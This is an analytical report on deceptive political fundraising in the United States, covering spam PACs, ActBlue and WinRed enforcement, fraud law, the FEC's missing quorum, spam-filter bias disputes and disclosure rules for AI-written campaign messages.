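A false deadline is a false claim, so the third condition should cover it, although the examples don't include one. Alarm is still allowed, so an email headed "all hope is lost" breaks no rule if its facts are right. The number of messages matters only if donors repeatedly complain that a group's appeals are excessive or aggressive, in which case ActBlue investigates.

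According to ActBlue's *Our Progress on Account Use Policy Enforcement*, a PAC can't use one small donor's $25 to "match" another's, because the PAC would have had the first $25 anyway. A group that advertises a match must also be able to document it. But ActBlue asks for the documents only when it chooses to, so a false offer can raise money before anyone checks it.

ActBlue also generally acts on impersonation only when the candidate's representatives or confused donors contact it, unless a group shows a pattern of violations, according to its *Protecting Against Impersonation and Unauthorized Use*. Donors who never discover the deception have no reason to complain.

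### What ActBlue has enforced

ActBlue has published three sets of enforcement figures, the later two in *Protecting the Movement* (2026) and *Reinforcing Trust* (2026):

| Period | Groups removed | Groups that corrected their practices | Groups under monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August to November 2025 | 16 | 44 | 96 |
| November 2025 to March 2026 | 27 | 24 | 72 |
| From April 2026, reported that summer | 7 | 18 | 84 |

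That makes 50 removals in about a year. ActBlue also turned away 63 applicants between August 2025 and the spring of 2026. Bonica counted 145 Democratic-aligned spam PACs, but ActBlue's updates don't list the groups it removed or how much they had raised, so the 50 removals could be a large or small share of the problem. In the first period, ActBlue most often removed PACs for failing to spend donations responsibly, so the record doesn't show how many groups lost access because of what they wrote.

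In the two weeks after the November 2025 election, groups created 92% fewer donation forms for matching offers than the average in previous cycles. A drop that large probably reflects the rule, at least in part. But November 2025 was an off-year election, and ActBlue doesn't specify which earlier cycles it averaged. The count would also miss any group that promised a match in an email but linked to an ordinary form.

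ActBlue has since added two smaller measures. Early in 2026 it published standards that require membership programs to offer something real, such as events or exclusive content. It later introduced a badge on forms that benefit a candidate's own committee, so that donors can tell them from outside groups' forms. Only people with a saved ActBlue account see the badge.

Critics doubted from the start that enforcement would be strict. Sifry reported a LinkedIn post by Josh Nelson, who runs the progressive ad platform Civic Shout, saying that the rules fell short of what he and 140 other Democratic operatives had requested months earlier. In November, Sludge (2025) quoted him saying that small donors were still fed up with "the spam, the fake matches, the guilt-tripping". Another concern is whether ActBlue has enough staff to investigate complaints. A report from Republican-led House committees,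 released by the Committee on House Administration, describes a mass departure from ActBlue's legal and compliance teams after the 2024 election, though the report comes from ActBlue's political opponents and is mainly about foreign donations.

### Did the rules reduce donations to spam PACs?

Bonica found that donations to spam PACs in the four months after the rules took effect were 33% higher than in the same months of 2023. He also identified 58 new Democratic PACs that had the features of spam PACs and had started raising money since the 2024 election. These figures show that the rules did not shut the business down, but not what would have happened without the rules.

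The two periods differ in more than ActBlue's policy. In late 2023 a Democrat was president, and in late 2025 Democrats were giving money to oppose Trump. The effect of the rules depends on how much donations would have grown anyway:

effect of the rules = 1.33 ÷ (1 + growth without the rules) − 1

If donations would otherwise have grown by 60%, the rules reduced them by 17%. If they would have grown by only 10%, they ended up 21% higher than expected, and the rules clearly failed to reduce them. (Both growth rates are invented.)

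A better comparison would also use the months before August 2025. If donations to spam PACs had been 60% above their 2023 level and were then only 33% above it, while donations to other Democratic groups kept growing as before, the rules would be a likely cause. Posner and colleagues used the same difference-in-differences method to study weekly donation boxes. Federal records contain the data for this comparison, including donations to PACs that moved to another platform.

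Even that comparison would measure only how much money groups raised, not how truthful their messages were. A PAC could drop its "500% match", send an equally alarming but accurate email, and raise just as much. To measure truthfulness, researchers would need to count the false claims in the same groups' emails before and after the change, and nobody appears to have published such a count.

### The Democratic National Committee and WinRed

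The Democratic National Committee (DNC) has acted against PACs that exploit the party's name. In October 2025, it sent a cease-and-desist letter to the super PAC National Democrats. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that the PAC had raised over $500,000, mostly in small donations, and had spent less than $10,000 on a single candidate. The DNC accused it of soliciting the money mainly through misleading texts.

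ActBlue cannot stop a group from fundraising. It had removed the PAC a week earlier, but the PAC's website was soon taking donations through another company, Numero. The removal may still have cost the PAC money, because ActBlue stores many Democratic donors' card details, and donors have to type them in again on a new form.

The DNC's letter also did not address alarming messages from the party itself. Bonica argued in *Spam PACs Raise Money by Deceiving Seniors* that the House and Senate campaign committees use the same tactics and so provide cover for everyone else. He asked party leaders to back ActBlue's rules publicly. Some candidates now advertise their restraint. Campaigns & Elections reported that Representative Pramila Jayapal sent a fundraising email headed "nothing will ever make us treat you like this", with screenshots of other groups' texts, including one that promised an "800%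 MATCH".

On the Republican side, WinRed has banned at least one candidate, who was running for Congress in Florida. His emails read as if they came from Trump or Governor Ron DeSantis and did not mention him, according to Mediaite's *Florida GOP Congressional Candidate Banned From Fundraising Platform WinRed*. WinRed does not appear to publish enforcement figures. In *WinRed's "No Comment" Speaks Volumes*, its rival ActBlue lists news stories in which WinRed did not respond to questions about suspicious or misleading fundraising.

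Trump's organization has policed the use of his name when it had a reason to. Mark Brnovich, a Senate candidate in Arizona, spent months inviting donors to join "Trump's Team". Scherer and Dawsey of The Washington Post reported that Trump's PAC threatened legal action in June 2022, after Trump had endorsed another candidate. In 2024, Trump's campaign asked candidates who used his name in appeals to give it at least 5% of the proceeds. A politician who controls the use of his name can protect donors from confusion, but he can also charge other candidates to use it.

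### Fraud prosecutions and the FEC

Prosecutors have won convictions against PAC operators for wire fraud, the federal crime of using electronic communications to cheat people out of money. Kelley Rogers, a consultant behind the Conservative Majority Fund, pleaded guilty in 2019 and was sentenced to three years. Another of his PACs raised about $2.2 million in 2013 while promising to help Ken Cuccinelli's campaign for governor of Virginia, but gave the campaign only $10,000. In 2021, prosecutors charged three men over two PACs that supposedly supported Trump and Hillary Clinton in 2016 but passed on almost none of the roughly $3.5 million they raised.

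In cases like these, bank records prove the lie by showing where the money went. They provide little evidence against ordinary spam PACs, which do spend some of their money on politics. The Supreme Court has held that high fundraising costs alone are not fraud. The ban on spending campaign money on personal expenses does not cover PACs, according to The Bulwark's *Harris Camp Warns Supporters*. Complaints to the FBI about deceptive PACs reached a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rising Scam Political Giving Sparks Federal Scrutiny and Debate*.

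State officials can also sue. In October 2024, Michigan's attorney general sued a Massachusetts man over websites that allegedly posed as the two national parties and took donations (Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Files Lawsuit Against Massachusetts Man* (2024)).

The FEC's main power over deceptive messages is a ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, which forbids raising money by falsely claiming to act for a candidate or party. The ban does not cover a PAC that gives its own name but exploits someone else's. Several PACs raised $14.3 million largely by using the name of Allen West, a former congressman from Florida. The FEC had "little doubt" that they had used his name and spent very little supporting him, but it concluded that the case was beyond its authority, according to Democracy Chronicles.

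The ban is also poorly suited to unwanted charges. The FEC's *Enforcement Priority System Dismissal Report* concerns a family who said WinRed had charged their mother's card $6,712.99 in recurring donations without her approval. The family had to complain under the misrepresentation law, although the dispute was about consent, not about anyone posing as a candidate.

The FEC has asked Congress for more power over fraudulent solicitations and scam PACs, according to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2023). Congress has not made a major change to campaign finance law since 2002 (Congressional Research Service, *The State of Campaign Finance Policy*, 2025).

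Since the spring of 2025, the FEC has lacked the four commissioners it needs to act, so it could not use its existing enforcement powers for most of the 2026 election cycle. Garrett (2025) explained for Congress that without this quorum the FEC cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law, although the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. In *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, FEC chair Broussard (2026) urged the Senate to fill the seats. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported that the commission still had only two members that October.

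Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that the Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December 2026 on a package of more than 100 nominees that would restore the Federal Election Commission's quorum. The law firm Perkins Coie expects a restored commission to resume investigations and settlements. But core decisions require four votes, so a commission with exactly four members, two from each party, can make them only when all four agree.

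### Why a false deadline is harder to punish than an unauthorized charge

The First Amendment protects political speech strongly, but it does not protect fraud. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The lead opinion distinguished such lies from false claims that people make to obtain money, which governments may punish. A deliberately false deadline in a fundraising email is therefore not automatically protected. The difficulty lies in proving the case:

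| | Unauthorized repeat charge | False matching offer | False deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to be shown | The donor did not agree to the charge | No one had agreed to match the gifts | The date had no significance, even to the campaign |
| Where the evidence is | Card statements and the donation page | The sender's records | The sender's intentions |
| What the donor lost | Money they never meant to give | Possibly the gift, if the match was the reason for it | Often only the chance to wait and think |

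A campaign can make almost any deadline true by setting itself a goal for midnight. The email is then misleading only in implying that a gift tomorrow would be worth less. A matching offer is a more specific claim, because it is false if no one has promised the money.

A false statement alone is also not enough to prove fraud. In *Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court allowed a state to sue fundraisers for lying about how much of each gift would reach a veterans' charity. But the state had to prove that the fundraisers knew the claim was false, that it mattered to donors, and that they intended to mislead donors and succeeded. It had to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than most civil cases use. It could be hard to prove that a false deadline mattered, because a donor who gave $15 to a favorite candidate might well have given it the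 next day.

In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who obtains money through an important lie can be guilty of wire fraud even without intending to cause the victim a financial loss. This weakens the defense that the money reached the right candidate. But prosecutors must still show that the lie was important, which is easier for a promise to triple someone's gift than for a countdown clock.

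A law against unauthorized charges avoids most of these problems because nobody has to judge a political message, only whether the donor agreed to pay. An official who punishes false deadlines has to decide which campaigns are lying, often just before an election, and may belong to a rival party. Federal appeals courts struck down laws against false campaign statements in Minnesota in 2014 and Ohio in 2016, partly because opponents could easily abuse them. Those laws covered claims about candidates and ballot measures, so a narrow law on fundraising claims might be upheld.

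Courts have protected even the use of a candidate's name. The FEC used to bar PACs from naming a candidate in the titles of their websites and social media pages without the candidate's approval. A PAC that wanted to promote Mike Huckabee sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court blocked the FEC from enforcing the rule against that PAC. ActBlue can forbid the same practice because it is private and the First Amendment restricts only governments.

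### Political exemptions in email and text-message law

The main federal law on unwanted email, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, bans deceptive subject lines and requires a way to unsubscribe. But it applies to commercial messages, and a request for a political donation is not one, so the law largely doesn't cover the six tactics in the Princeton study. For example, a campaign can put "Re:" on an email to someone who has never written to it without breaking this law, though a wine seller that did the same could break it.

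Text messages face a stricter law, but it has a large gap. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires a sender to get the recipient's consent before using an autodialer to call or text a cell phone, including for political messages. The American Association of Political Consultants challenged this restriction, and in 2020 the Supreme Court left it in place. A year later, in *Facebook v. Duguid*, the Court defined an autodialer as a system that generates phone numbers randomly or in sequence. Campaigns text people from lists they have bought or collected, so most of their systems don't count as autodialers. The national do-not-call list doesn't stop these texts either, because it covers sales calls.

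People can still reply "STOP", but that applies to only one sender, so it does little once a number is on many lists. The journalist Dhruv Mehrotra received nearly 2,000 fundraising texts meant for someone else and traced them through politicians and data brokers (Political Wire, *The Center of America’s Political Spam Text Hell*, 2026).

### Spam filters and the dispute over partisan bias

Email providers can also set their own rules for senders. Since 2024, Gmail has told bulk senders to keep spam reports below 0.3% of recipients, which gives campaigns a reason to care about people who dislike a message. In the earlier example of a million subscribers, the alarming email raised more money but put off most of the list. If 4,000 subscribers (0.4%) reported it as spam, it would exceed Gmail's limit, and the campaign's next emails might not reach the inbox.

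But spam reports measure annoyance, not dishonesty, so a false matching offer that people believe may draw few complaints. Campaigns can also lower their complaint rate by emailing only people who have responded before. That would send a larger share of the emails to people susceptible to pressure, who made up most of the alarming email's donors.

The best-known study of these filters, *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022), examined political bias. The researchers opened 102 accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, signed them up for emails from 236 candidates, and collected 318,108 emails from July through November 2020. In accounts that nobody touched, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones to spam. Outlook and Yahoo sent a larger share of Democratic emails to spam. Outlook diverted 95.8% of Democratic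 emails and 75.4% of Republican ones, and the gap at Yahoo was 14 percentage points.

The researchers then compared Democratic and Republican emails with similar features, such as length, capital letters, links and topic. Gmail's gap shrank for some topics but always stayed above 40 points. They concluded that the sender's party seemed to play some role, but said they had no reason to think the companies intended this. Gmail's filter might have learned from users who reported certain campaigns' emails.

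The matching could not rule out that explanation, because it did not cover how recipients had treated each campaign's earlier emails. A filter that relies on spam reports would treat two identical emails differently if one sender had annoyed more people. The study's own tests suggest that users' actions matter a great deal at Gmail:

| What the researchers did in Gmail | Democratic emails sent to spam | Republican emails sent to spam |
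|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Repeatedly moved inbox emails to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Repeatedly moved spam emails to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

These results show how Gmail responds to one user's choices, but they don't establish whether other users' reports caused the original gap. The opposite pattern at Outlook and Yahoo is hard to explain if Republican emails were more objectionable to everyone. The three services may have different users, or their filters may weigh different factors.

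Republicans treated the study as proof of bias. Google responded with a pilot program that let verified campaigns bypass its ordinary spam detection. The FEC approved the program in August 2022, and it ended the following January. The Republican National Committee did not take part and sued Google, alleging that its emails went to spam at the end of each month, when it raised the most money. That timing is consistent with either deliberate suppression or a filter that reacts to a burst of deadline emails. Iqbal and colleagues had found that Gmail sent a larger share of both parties' emails to spam in weeks when the parties sent more. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2023 and again in 2024, and the FEC dismissed a separate Republican complaint.

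The dispute returned in 2025. According to The National Pulse, a conservative site, the Republican firm Targeted Victory reported that Gmail flagged an email with a WinRed link but delivered an otherwise identical one with an ActBlue link. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission then demanded an explanation from Google. In *GOP Cries Censorship Over Spam Filters That Work* (Krebs on Security, 2025), spam experts said that filters blocked WinRed's emails more because its sending methods had become much more like a spammer's.

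Targeted Victory's test is good evidence that the link mattered, but it doesn't show why. Spam filters commonly rate a link by the past messages of everyone who has used it. Thousands of campaigns share WinRed's web address, so aggressive senders could cause more of everyone's messages to be marked as spam. If so, a fundraising platform has its own reason to discipline its customers.

Phone carriers rely more on registration. They block texts sent by software from ordinary ten-digit numbers unless the sender has registered. Political groups usually confirm their identity through a nonprofit called Campaign Verify. Registration makes senders easier to trace but does not involve checking whether their messages are true.

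Phone makers have started filtering too. In 2025 the NRSC warned that a new iPhone setting, which moves texts from unknown senders to a separate folder, could cost it $25 million in donations from people who had not saved its number.

### Disclosure rules for AI messages

In late 2026, few rules in force apply specifically to fundraising messages written by AI. Campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message that they are texting with a bot. In July, New Jersey was considering a rule on campaigns that use generative AI to give voters election information, according to NPR. An older California law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot while concealing that it is one to sell something or influence a vote, but it is unclear whether asking for a donation counts as either.

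Federal regulators have mostly applied existing law to AI. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) confirmed that the restrictions on robocalls cover AI-generated voices, so calls that use them generally need the recipient's consent. It also proposed requiring disclosure in AI-generated calls and texts but does not appear to have adopted this. The same year, the FEC declined to write new rules for AI and stated that its ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology someone uses. Using a bot to ask for money while falsely claiming to speak for a candidate is already illegal, but the FEC lacked the quorum it needed to enforce the ban during the 2026 campaign.

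States that do more than require disclosure risk losing in court. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content, ruling that it violated free-speech protections. Disclosure requirements are legally safer because the Supreme Court has long upheld rules that political ads identify who paid for them.

An AI label would correct the false belief that a candidate is personally replying. This matters because several elderly donors in CNN's investigation believed they were writing to a politician. But people wrote many of the messages that misled them, so an AI label would not apply to those. The label also doesn't show whether a deadline or a matching offer is real, and it may not make readers more cautious. In an experiment with about 1,600 Americans, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found that labeling policy arguments as AI-written did not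 make them less persuasive.

A label also wouldn't reduce the number of messages, since adding a sentence to a text costs almost nothing. Recipients might delete labeled messages sooner, but a sender can make up for that by sending more. EMILY's List, a Democratic PAC, has tried to address the volume more directly by offering to send fewer appeals to supporters who gave at least $15 a month, Campaigns & Elections reported. This might suit contented donors, though they would be paying the PAC to send them fewer emails.

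Targeting is even harder to address with a label on each message. A donor who receives an alarming email cannot tell that other supporters got a calm one, or that the sender chose the alarming version because of the donor's past donations. Meta's public ad library shows the ages of people who see political ads, but emails and texts have no such archive. If campaigns had to submit every version they sent to an archive, with the number and general type of recipients, researchers could look for this kind of targeting without seeing anyone's name.

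Donation platforms could also limit the harm without judging any message, because they can see how often each person gives. The 91-year-old woman in Indianapolis made more than 25,000 donations in nine years. A limit of three a day would have stopped at least 60% of them, unless she had confirmed by phone that she wanted to give more.
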